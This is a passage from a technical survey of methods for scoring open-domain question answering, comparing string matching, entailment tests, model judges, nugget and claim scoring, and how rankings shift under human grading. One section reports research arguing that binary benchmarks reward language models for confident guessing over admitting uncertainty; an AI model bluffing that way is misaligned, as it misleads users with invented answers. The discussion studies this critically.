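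Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, split the decision into two steps. One pair of small classifiers predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when", and which rule applies. A final classifier then combines those predictions with the words and the overlap scores. Two of their examples show why this might help:

- For the US president in 2023, the reference is "Joe Biden" and the candidate "Joseph Biden". F1 is 0.5, and the answer is right because the two are common names for one person.
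- For when Biden became president, the reference is "Jan 20, 2021" and the candidate "2021". F1 is again 0.5, but the rules demand the exact date, so the answer is wrong.

*PEDANTS* scores 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. Using GPT-4 as the judge took 140 minutes and cost about $120. Li, Mondal and colleagues found GPT-4 the most dependable method across eight datasets and *PEDANTS* the next best. But *PEDANTS* is a small classifier limited to the vocabulary of its training data. If "cold" and "chilly" weren't in that data, it falls back on the word comparison it was meant to replace.

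### Entailment between the two answers

Another approach uses models already trained for natural language inference (NLI). These models take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A premise entails a hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis.

A bare answer such as "Oak Island" is not a claim and entails nothing, so it must be combined with its question before entailment can be tested. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, merged the question and answer into a statement and used NLI to verify the answer. They found that this works, but that it works better with training data made for question answering. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, used the same conversion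 to compare a candidate answer with a reference answer. For the question of where *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed, the reference becomes "The TV show The Curse of Oak Island is filmed on Oak Island". Testing entailment in both directions gives four possible outcomes.

| Does the candidate entail the reference? | Does the reference entail the candidate? | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equivalent | "Oak Island" |
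| Yes | No | Superior, more informative | "on Oak Island, a small island off the coast of Nova Scotia, Canada" |
| No | Yes | Inferior, more general | "Nova Scotia, Canada" |
| No | No | Wrong | "Iceland" |

Yao and Barbosa accept every group except the last. They tested this on five systems' answers to Natural Questions, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite the answers as statements and to test entailment. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with human ones.

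| System that answered | String matching | GPT-3.5 as a judge, best prompt | GPT-3.5 testing entailment | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR-FiD (copies spans) | 89.7 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 96.3 |
| InstructGPT | 84.8 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT | 80.3 | 84.5 | 88.9 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4 | 82.5 | 86.0 | 90.1 | 96.6 |
| BingChat | 82.3 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 95.5 |

For the four systems that write their own text, the same model's judgments matched people's more often when it was asked about entailment than when it was asked directly whether the answer was correct. But much of the benefit depended on GPT-3.5. When smaller models did the rewriting and the entailment test, the advantage over string matching was at most 3 points, and there was no advantage for DPR-FiD and BingChat.

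Yao and Barbosa also offer a replacement for F1's partial credit that measures missing information instead of missing words. They had GPT-3.5 explain what extra assumptions lead from the reference answer to the candidate, then score how hard that inference was. Given an answer that people accepted and one they rejected, this score ranks the accepted one higher about 91% of the time, compared with 78% for F1.

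An entailment test detects different errors depending on its direction. If the candidate must entail the reference, the test covers the first condition of answer equivalence but not the second. "A and B" entails A whatever B is, so a correct answer with a false addition still passes. If the reference must entail the candidate, answers with unsupported additions fail, but so do answers with true and useful ones, and vague answers pass. For example, "filmed on an island" would count as correct when the reference answer is Oak Island.

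Researchers use the name "NLI score" for entailment tests that run in either direction. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) tests whether the candidate answer entails the reference. Dado and colleagues cite that paper for their own entailment score but describe it as testing whether the reference entails the candidate. Two papers' NLI scores may therefore penalise opposite faults, much as two "exact match" scores may follow different rules.

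### A prompted model judge

The third way of comparing meanings, a model judge, needs only a prompt and no training. In *LIT-RAGBench*, a benchmark for answering from supplied documents, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4.1 the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. The model returns 1 if the candidate is consistent in meaning with the reference and 0 otherwise. They consider this task relatively easy for a model because it has a reference answer to compare against. Seeing the question can change the verdict. When a question asked for data capacity in gigabytes, "500 MB" counted as wrong, although it is the same amount as the correct answer, "0.5 GB".

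Dado and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge, with a longer prompt that describes the task. The judge should require only one of the listed reference answers, and mark down answers that bury the correct fact or mix it with incorrect claims. It must briefly explain its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | Fully correct and precise |
| 7–8 | Mostly correct, with minor redundant details |
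| 4–6 | Partly matching, or buried in irrelevant information |
| 2–3 | Wrong but loosely related |
| 0–1 | Completely wrong |

This prompt covers both conditions of answer equivalence because it penalises missing and unwanted content. But it gives the judge only the reference and candidate answers, so without the question the judge would lack the context to determine whether "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers". Like F1, the rubric can also give misleading partial credit, since a wrong answer can earn 2 or 3 points for being related to the right one. Different prompts make a model judge measure different things, so readers need to know the prompt to interpret the scores. Large judges often agree with people, but they make errors of their own.

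### A small model against GPT-4o

Balamurali and Cheng asked whether a much smaller model could do the same job. They used DeBERTa-v3-large, an NLI model that needs no further training, and added the question to the start of both answers. A logistic regression, fitted on 5,000 HotpotQA questions, combines the model's entailment probability with a yes-or-no flag for containment match to give a probability that the answer is correct.

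They tested the method on DIVER-QA, their own set of 3,000 answers. Five language models each answered 600 questions from five datasets, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and three people judged each answer. Besides accuracy, they report the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
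| NLI with containment flag | 84.5 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 83.6 | 0.64 |
| NLI alone | 83.6 | 0.65 |
| BEM | 82.3 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 56.2 | 0.00 |
| Token F1, cut-off 0.5 | 28.5 | 0.07 |

The abstract of *Revisiting NLI* reports 89.9% for both its method and GPT-4o, which does not match these results. In both sets of figures, the two perform about equally well, and the NLI model has orders of magnitude fewer parameters than GPT-4o.

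The table exaggerates some of the differences between methods. F1 did badly mainly because of its cut-off, which fails a candidate containing the whole reference answer once it is three times as long, as most full sentences are. F1 rejected nearly every answer and was right 28.5% of the time, so about 70% of the answers must have been correct, and a program that accepted all of them would have scored about that much. GPT-4o had to reply with a single digit and no reasoning, and Balamurali and Cheng acknowledge that other prompts might improve the judges. They also did not report how the containment flag performs alone, so the results don't show how much better the NLI model is than the simplest rule that tolerates long answers.

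## The case for judging everything the answer says

The methods described so far all compare a candidate answer with a reference answer, which usually covers a single fact. Language models often add other claims, which can't be checked against the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered 86 of 301 Natural Questions items incorrectly. In 47 of the 86, they could not trace what the model had written to any source. GPT-4, judging with access to the reference answers, still accepted 9 of the 47.

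Some researchers therefore consider agreement with a reference answer too narrow a target, however one measures it. They want to know whether everything in the answer is true, whether sources support it, and whether it covers what the asker needed. Many would also give an honest "I don't know" a better score than a wrong answer. No single method in use does all of this.

### TREC's four labels

TREC's question answering track already worked partly this way in 2002. Participants had to return an answer together with a document that supported it, and human assessors read both. Until 2001, the assessors accepted any short piece of text that contained a correct answer. When the question was which US river is known as the Big Muddy, they marked both "the Mississippi" and "Mud Island,;Mississippi;"The;-- history,;Memphis" as correct, as containment match would.

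From 2002, the track required exact answers, and assessors gave each response one of four labels. *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) defines the labels as follows. The last column adds the score exact match would give the same response.

| Label | Meaning | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Exactly a correct answer, and the document supports it | 1 if the key has this wording, otherwise 0 |
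| Not exact | Correct and supported, but with extra text or a part missing | Usually 0 |
| Not supported | Contains a correct answer, but the document does not support it | 1 or 0, depending only on the wording |
| Wrong | No correct answer, or no response to the question | 0 |

Exact match scores a "not exact" answer the same as a "wrong" one, although a system that returns "Mississippi in" has found the river and only needs to trim its answer better. It also can't separate "not supported" from "right" because it doesn't use the document. The Jack Johnson answer would count as right even though its document did not support it.

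TREC's official score discarded much of this detail, since only "right" counted as correct. The assessors also had to mark a correct answer inexact if it came with a justification. Under that rule, a modern assistant would lose its point for adding a sentence of explanation, even a true and helpful one.

The 2002 track also rewarded systems for knowing when they were likely to be wrong. Voorhees wrote that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "Don't know". Systems could return "NIL" if they thought the documents held no answer, which was correct for 46 of the 500 questions. They also had to list their responses from most to least confident. For a test of Q questions, the score was

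(1/Q) × the sum, over each position i in the list, of (number correct in the first i responses) / i.

A system that answers one of two questions correctly scores (1/1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75 if it lists the correct response first, and (0/1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.25 if it lists it second. One system beat another on this score because it ordered its answers better, even though 54.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 58.0% of the other system's.

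### Splitting an answer into claims

A four-way label suits an answer of a few words. A paragraph can contain ten statements, some true and some false, so FActScore, a method from 2023 for scoring biographies written by language models, judges them one at a time:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims that each state one fact. "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three claims, about her birthplace, her profession and her prizes.
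2. For each claim, a program finds relevant passages in Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support it.
3. The score is the share of claims that have support.

Ragas, a widely used set of scores for RAG systems, calculates faithfulness in much the same way but checks the claims against the documents the system retrieved, so the two methods can score the same sentence differently. If a retrieved page gives a wrong date and the model repeats it, the claim is faithful but false. If the model adds a true claim from memory, Ragas counts it as unsupported. Ragas measures relevance separately, by having a model write questions that the answer would fit and comparing them with the original question. K-Precision, a string score that takes less compute, counts the answer's words that also appear in the documents.

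The TREC Retrieval-Augmented Generation track checks whole sentences instead of claims. In its 2025 edition, systems wrote answers of up to 400 words and cited documents for each sentence. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe how an assessor compares each sentence with the first document it cites. Full support earns 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. The track then divides the total in two ways:

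- Weighted precision divides it by the number of citations checked.
- Weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences.

If one sentence of a three-sentence answer has full support, one has partial support and one has no citation, precision is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. A system can't raise its recall by leaving doubtful sentences uncited, but leaving a true sentence uncited also lowers recall.

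All these scores ignore what an answer leaves out. A system that makes one safe claim and stops gets 100%. One request in the 2025 track was about the societal impact of sports, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. The first sentence of one answer called this impact "multi-faceted" and listed the same four topics. That sentence was rated fully supported, although it added almost nothing to the request.

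### Counting the facts an answer needs

Nugget scoring instead starts with a list of facts that a good answer should contain, called nuggets, and counts how many are present. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) introduced it for questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", which have no single short answer. An assessor listed six facts about Reeve and marked three as vital, meaning that a good answer must include them: his acting career, his accident and his treatment. The other three, including his activism on spinal cord injuries, were optional.

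One system's response contained the first two vital facts and his activism. Recall counts only vital facts, so it was 2/3. For precision, Voorhees had wanted to divide the number of listed facts in the response by the number of all facts in it, but assessors in a trial found counting them all unworkable. She used length instead. A response gets an allowance of 100 characters for each listed fact it contains, vital or optional, so this one got 300. Precision is 1 for a response within its allowance and allowance / length for a longer one.

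The final score combines recall R and precision P, with recall weighted five times as heavily:

F = 26RP / (25P + R)

This gives the Reeve response 0.68 if it fits within 300 characters, 0.66 at 600, and still 0.55 at 3,000. Giving precision more weight moved a terse system, which averaged 165 characters, up the ranking and moved the leader, which averaged 936, down. The length penalty also doesn't depend on truth, so a false sentence about Reeve lowers the score as much as a true one of the same length that isn't on the list.

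Language models have since taken over much of the work. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the program that the TREC RAG track used in 2024, with GPT-4o at each step:

1. The model reads documents that are at least related to the query, and builds and revises a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each.
2. It labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the 20 most important.
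3. It reads a system's answer and decides whether each nugget is fully present, partly present or absent. The wording may be completely different.
4. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that are fully present.

One query from Bing's search logs was about how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade. These are five of its nuggets and the verdicts on one answer.

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
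|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Fully |
| Their trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partly |

If these were the whole list, the answer would score 2/4, or 0.5. Exact match can't score answers to such a query, because no short string answers it. But nugget scoring measures only recall, as Pradeep and colleagues stress, so the answer would still score 0.5 if it had also dated the trade to the wrong century.

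In 2025, the track moved to longer requests, such as the one about sports, and divided each into subtopics. A subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets. This comes closer to measuring whether the answer was useful, since an answer with ten facts about athletes' pay and none about equipment covers only part of the request. But the organisers generated these requests automatically from groups of related search queries, so the list of needed facts is still someone else's estimate of what a real asker would want.

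It is fairly easy to check lists for both omissions and false additions. *ListQA* asks, for example, which Bruno Mars songs received nominations for a choreography award in years when he was both performer and choreographer. Its scoring program pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar reference item, using each item only once, and a model judge then checks each pair. Leftover items in the model's list count as wrong. The Bruno Mars question has three correct answers, so a model that names two of them and invents a third gets 2/3 for both precision and recall. The pairing matters because a judge that sees the whole list at once tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible.

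### A separate grade for not answering

A short question needs only one fact, so there is less to split or count. The main change for these questions is that a refusal to answer no longer counts as an error. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, uses a model judge to sort answers into three grades. An answer is "correct" if it contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference, and "not attempted" if it does neither. SimpleQA Verified, a smaller, corrected version that Google researchers published in 2025, keeps these grades. The judge does not check other claims in the answer unless they contradict the reference, so SimpleQA covers only a small part of what an answer says.

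CRAG, a benchmark for RAG systems that Meta researchers published in 2024, subtracts points for errors. Its automatic grading gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. Human graders can also give 0.5 for a useful answer with a minor flaw.

The difference from exact match is easiest to see on a question that few models can answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

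| Answer | Exact match | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct date | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| 3 July | 0 | −1 |

Under exact match, the three wrong dates and three answers of "I don't know" both total 0. With the penalty, the wrong dates total −3. A wrong date is also worse for the asker, who may put it in a calendar, whereas someone who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere.

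The penalty can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose that two systems answer 100 questions, and one of them declines 40.

| | Cautious system | Guessing system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 45 |
| Not attempted | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong | 20 | 55 |
| Share correct, as in exact match | 40% | 45% |
| Share correct among attempted | 67% | 45% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average score with CRAG's penalty | 0.20 | −0.10 |

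SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the two shares above it. It favours the cautious system here, but guessing can still raise it. The score equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. An extra guess therefore raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. The cautious system scores 0.50, so it would gain from any guess with a better than 25% chance of being right. With CRAG's penalty, it would need a better than 50% chance.

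### Why binary scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues turn this arithmetic into a general argument about benchmarks. If a model has probability p of being right, and a correct answer earns 1 and everything else 0, then answering earns p on average and declining earns 0. Answering is better whenever p is above 0, even if the model is guessing one date out of 365. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers, by tuning models to do well on benchmarks, end up training them to bluff. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test on which a blank answer guarantees a zero but a wild guess might be right.

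"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still place "I don't know" below an answer with invented details. None of the ten is an open-domain question answering benchmark, but exact match on Natural Questions or TriviaQA is also binary and gives "I don't know" no credit. Token F1 may reward guessing even more, since a wrong answer can share words with the reference. In the example from SQuAD, "P is not equal to NP" earned 0.84, while "I don't know" would have earned 0.

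The same argument applies to systems that retrieve documents. Retrieval can make a model unsure about fewer questions, but when a search finds nothing useful, a binary score still rewards guessing over abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should choose a confidence threshold t and state it in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

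p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in CRAG, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. In a version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call tests that state their penalty "open-rubric" evaluations. They want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few extra tests for false claims would carry little weight against the many that reward guessing.

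The mathematics establishes what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of the guessing by real models comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to the first stage of training, before anyone grades answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model at that stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Someone also has to choose the size of the penalty. Ideally it would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm differs between a pub quiz and a drug dose, so Kalai and colleagues settle for somewhat arbitrary thresholds that the model is told about.

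### Cost and disagreement

The most practical objection to judging whole answers is the labour. TREC's assessors needed about 2.5 hours per query to write nuggets from scratch, and about an hour to edit a list that a model had drafted. They then had to read every answer. In 2024, they could assess only 45 of the 146 sets of answers that participants submitted, and Pradeep and colleagues had complete human judgments for 56 of the 301 queries. Automatic claim checking avoids this work, but a model has to split each answer into claims and check each one. This takes a lot of computing and adds little information when the answer is two words long and makes only one claim.

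People also disagree about what to count. Voorhees illustrated the problem by asking how many facts are in a fragment of the Reeve response, "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". A language model will always produce a number, but how it divides the text into claims is still arbitrary and affects the score. For example, an answer might make one true claim and then say that Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912 (the second was in 1911). The answer scores 1/2 if the model treats the statement about the prizes as one claim, and 2/3 if it counts each prize separately.

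The choice of vital facts varies too. On the same 20 queries, human assessors marked 59% of the nuggets they wrote as vital, while GPT-4o marked 70% of its own. Assessors disagreed even over TREC's four labels. In 2002, three assessors judged each response, and they disagreed on half of the responses that at least one assessor had not marked wrong. A third of the disagreements were between "right" and "not exact". For the question of who was married to Tom Cruise, some assessors accepted "Kidman" and others required "Nicole Kidman".

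These disputes affected the ranking of systems much less than the scores of individual answers. When Voorhees ranked the 2002 systems by the number of right answers, the rankings from different assessors had an average Kendall's τ of 0.945, where 1 means identical order. The few large changes in ranking under the confidence-based score involved systems whose scores differed by less than 0.07, which she considered too close to separate.

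Model judges show a similar pattern, with weaker agreement. Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic nugget scores with scores for which people had edited the nuggets and judged the answers. The two rankings of systems had a τ of 0.89 overall, but the average τ on individual queries was only 0.49. The overall τ fell to 0.73 when the comparison used nuggets that people had written from scratch. Pradeep and colleagues concluded that the automatic method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. This is a serious weakness, because such diagnosis is one of the main reasons to examine everything an answer says.

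Claim checking also depends on which model is the judge. Levy and colleagues computed Ragas faithfulness with GPT-5.1, which had also written the answers. When they had Claude Opus 4.7 score 220 of the examples with the same instructions, the two judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless you know which model assigned it.

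Pradeep and colleagues recovered some of the lost agreement by having people edit the list of needed facts and using a model only to check answers against it. This raised the average τ on single queries from 0.49 to 0.66. A person spends an hour on each query, but the same list can then score any number of systems.

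## How many correct answers string scores miss, and whether rankings change

A score that misses many correct answers can still compare systems fairly, as Dhingra and colleagues argued, if it treats all the systems alike. What matters is the share of each system's correct answers that the score accepts, which we can call the capture rate. Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, so approximately

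exact match = true accuracy × capture rate.

A system with 70% accuracy scores 56% if string matching credits 80% of its correct answers. A better system, with 75% accuracy, scores only 45% if string matching credits 60% of its correct answers. To find out whether such reversals happen in practice, researchers have people grade the same answers and compare the resulting ranking with the one from string scores.

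### Eight systems in 2020

EfficientQA was a 2020 competition for open-domain systems, and most of its tracks limited storage. Its questions came from Google users, as in Natural Questions, and each had up to five reference answers. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports exact match for the leading systems, along with ratings of each answer by three people. Raters first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and noted whether it was ambiguous. They then rated the answer definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some interpretation of the question) or definitely incorrect. The table counts answers that at least two raters called definitely correct.

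| System | Exact match (%) | Definitely correct (%) | Relative rise (%) | Capture rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.00 | 65.80 | 21.9 | 82 |
| FB Hybrid | 53.89 | 67.38 | 25.0 | 80 |
| FB system | 53.33 | 65.18 | 22.2 | 82 |
| Ousia-Tohoku Soseki | 50.17 | 62.01 | 23.6 | 81 |
| BUT R2-D2 | 47.28 | 58.96 | 24.7 | 80 |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.44 | 39.40 | 17.8 | 85 |
| NAVER RDR | 32.06 | 42.23 | 31.7 | 76 |
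| UCLNLP-FB (29M) | 26.78 | 32.45 | 21.2 | 83 |

The scores of seven systems rose by roughly 18% to 25%, and NAVER RDR's score rose by 32%. If "possibly correct" answers also count, the seven systems' scores rise by 42% to 54% and NAVER RDR's by 71%.

Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that Lin and Voorhees used to compare rankings, looks at every pair of systems. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

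τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

with an adjustment for ties. Eight systems make 28 pairs. Exact match and the raters disagreed on two of them, so τ is (26 − 2) / 28, or 0.86.

In one of the two pairs, MS UnitedQA led FB Hybrid by only 0.11 points on exact match and trailed it by 1.6 according to the raters. In the other, UCLNLP-FB led NAVER RDR by 1.4 points on exact match, but the raters put NAVER RDR 2.8 points ahead. Both of these systems had entered the track for systems under 500 megabytes, so the track's winner depended on the scoring method. This second reversal is harder to dismiss because Min and colleagues warn that rankings may change when systems are within about one point of each other, and the exact match gap here was slightly larger.

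UCLNLP-FB stored over two million question-answer pairs, including those from Natural Questions, and returned the stored answer to the most similar question. NAVER RDR copied its answers from Wikipedia passages. Reusing annotators' answers probably made UCLNLP-FB's wording match the answer key more often. In samples of 100 development questions, exact match missed 18 of UCLNLP-FB's 50 correct answers and 29 of NAVER RDR's 63. One of the missed NAVER RDR answers was "gt500", where the reference answer was "Shelby Mustang GT500".

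Ambiguous questions don't explain the reversal. On the half of the questions that had enough reference answers and that no rater called ambiguous, NAVER RDR's lead grew to 7.7 points. Min and colleagues say the overall ranking didn't change on this subset, although MS UnitedQA and FB system, which were less than a point apart, swapped places.

### Twelve systems and 301 questions

All the EfficientQA systems had learned from the benchmark's own training questions. Kamalloo and colleagues added a general-purpose language model to the comparison. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 randomly chosen Natural Questions items. Ten systems had been trained for the task and retrieved Wikipedia passages. One of the ten, DPR, copies its answer from a passage, and most of the others combine a retriever with FiD, which reads many passages and writes a short answer. The other two were both InstructGPT,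 answering closed-book. In the zero-shot setting it received only the question, and in the few-shot setting it also received 64 example questions with their reference answers.

The systems produced 1,490 distinct answers. Two members of the team judged each one without knowing which system had written it or whether it was a reference answer. They could use a search engine to look for evidence. They disagreed on 202 answers, mostly to questions that were ambiguous, time-dependent or asked for a list, and a third person settled those. The table also includes results from BEM, the small classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on human ratings, and from InstructGPT used as a judge.

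| System | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | Model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| RocketQAv2 & FiD | 49.8 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
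| GAR+ & FiD | 50.8 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 67.1 | 69.4 |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| Contriever & FiD | 46.5 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| ANCE+ & FiD | 48.2 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Systems scored 24 points higher on average when people judged their answers. Zero-shot InstructGPT rose from 12.6% to 71.4%, which moved it from last place, far behind every other system, to a tie for fourth. Few-shot InstructGPT moved from second-to-last to first.

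Kendall's τ with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for token F1, 0.70 for BEM, 0.75 for the model judge and 0.79 with GPT-4 as the judge. Neither BEM nor either judge ranked the few-shot setting first, partly because they accepted false statements in the longer zero-shot answers.

The τ of 0.23 for exact match is mostly due to InstructGPT. Exact match puts 24 of the 66 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and 17 of those include InstructGPT. Without its two rows, τ rises to 0.66 for exact match and 0.84 for token F1. Seven reversed pairs remain among the ten trained systems. In each, the exact match scores are within two points of each other, which is six questions out of 301. The gap can be larger under human evaluation, where EviGen was six points behind FiD-KD despite being one point ahead on exact match.

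The two InstructGPT settings use the same model, so comparing them shows how much wording matters. The 64 few-shot examples raised exact match by 21.3 points but human-judged accuracy by only 4.4, so most of the apparent improvement came from wording closer to the reference answers. Even with the examples, exact match captured only 45% of InstructGPT's correct answers, compared with 69% to 78% for the trained systems. Those systems had seen thousands of the benchmark's answers in training and could take their wording from Wikipedia, as the benchmark's annotators had.

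### Which correct answers exact match missed

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected.

| Reason for the mismatch | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 50.3 | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| List questions | 20.6 | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly, missing from the key |
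| Different granularity | 15.0 | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the US flag got its 50th star |
| Ambiguous question or faulty reference | about 14 | "K'iche" as the reference answer for Mexico's largest ethnic group, instead of "Mestizos" |

A fifth category covers numbers that are equal or nearly equal, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees". It must be very small, since the other four add up to about 100%.

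A better answer key could fix some of the misses in each group. In the largest group, people and places with several names account for 9.3% of all misses, and adding aliases would deal with these. Another 10.1% are sentences that contain the reference answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Extra references would hardly help with those, but containment match or asking for short answers would. The most common subgroup, at 11.4%, is answers with a few words more or fewer than the reference, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens". Patterns could match many of these, but someone would have to anticipate which words are optional.

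Whoever maintains the answer key can correct a faulty reference answer. Dates are nearly as easy to fix, since a pattern can accept both a year and a full date, but someone must first decide whether the year is enough. Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators accepted "1960" for "July 4, 1960", while under the quiz rules in *PEDANTS*, "2021" is wrong for the day Biden became president. Part of the 15% therefore depends on how strict the graders are.

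List questions are harder because a key can include every member of a closed set, but not every acceptable example of a government monopoly. Some ambiguous questions have answers that change over time. The right answer to "When does the next episode of *iZombie* air?" depends on the day someone asks, so the benchmark would have to drop the question or add a date to it.

Comparing answers by meaning still requires a more complete answer key. BEM rejected 217 of the 493 answers, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. All three accepted most answers that had the same meaning as the reference or gave a different level of detail. They did much worse on list questions, and little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

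### The same test with patterns

Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the comparison on CuratedTREC, whose reference answers are regular expressions. They used 444 questions from the 2002 evaluation and the seven models that needed no further training. The retrieval systems searched about a million news articles from the late 1990s, and InstructGPT again answered without retrieval.

The patterns gave scores 9.9 points below human judgment on average, much closer than exact match came on Natural Questions. They also ranked the models in the same order as people did, except for the two InstructGPT settings. These results support using patterns to fix exact match, but the questions were also different, and ambiguous and outdated ones had already been removed from CuratedTREC by hand.

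Rankings were less stable when the comparison included an older system. LCCmain2002, the best system of the 2002 evaluation, scored 88.1% by pattern matching, ahead of every modern model. When people judged the modern models' answers, zero-shot InstructGPT beat that score by 1.9 points and few-shot InstructGPT by 2.9. The comparison is slightly uneven because the annotators did not re-judge LCCmain2002's answers. However, TREC had compiled its patterns from participants' submissions, so they probably already covered most of that system's wordings.

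### Does answer style explain the reversals?

These results suggest that string scores rank systems fairly well when the systems phrase their answers alike, and badly when they don't. SQuAD fits this explanation, since the three systems that Bulian and colleagues tested on it all copied spans from the same paragraph. Exact match gave BiDAF 71.6%, XLNet 88.6% and Luke 89.8%, and human judges ranked them in the same order. But Luke's lead over XLNet shrank from 1.2 points under exact match to 0.1 under human judgment, which is within the margin of error and so doesn't show that Luke is better.

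Yao and Barbosa used answers from five systems, taken from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023). One system was trained for the task, and the other four are general-purpose models. Removing questions with outdated references left 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, all five systems changed rank when human grading replaced string matching. One system beat another by 7.2 points on string matching but lost to it by 7.3 under human grading. On TriviaQA, the order of the five systems stayed the same.

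Differences in style are therefore not enough to change a ranking. The answer key also matters, and TriviaQA's key lists many aliases for each answer. Every system's string-matching score on TriviaQA was more than 94% of its score from human judges, so string matching could not penalize some systems much more than others.

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) kept answer style more uniform by giving five language models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B) the same prompt and 300 questions from each of several benchmarks. Three graduate students judged the answers. The string score was containment match, which accepted only 11 wrong answers among 7,500. It ranked the models in the same order as the judges did on HotpotQA and on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions drawn from Natural Questions. One pair of models swapped places on TriviaQA, and two pairs did on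 Natural Questions.

The next table gives the range of capture rates in each comparison, and the largest lead on the string score that human judgment reversed.

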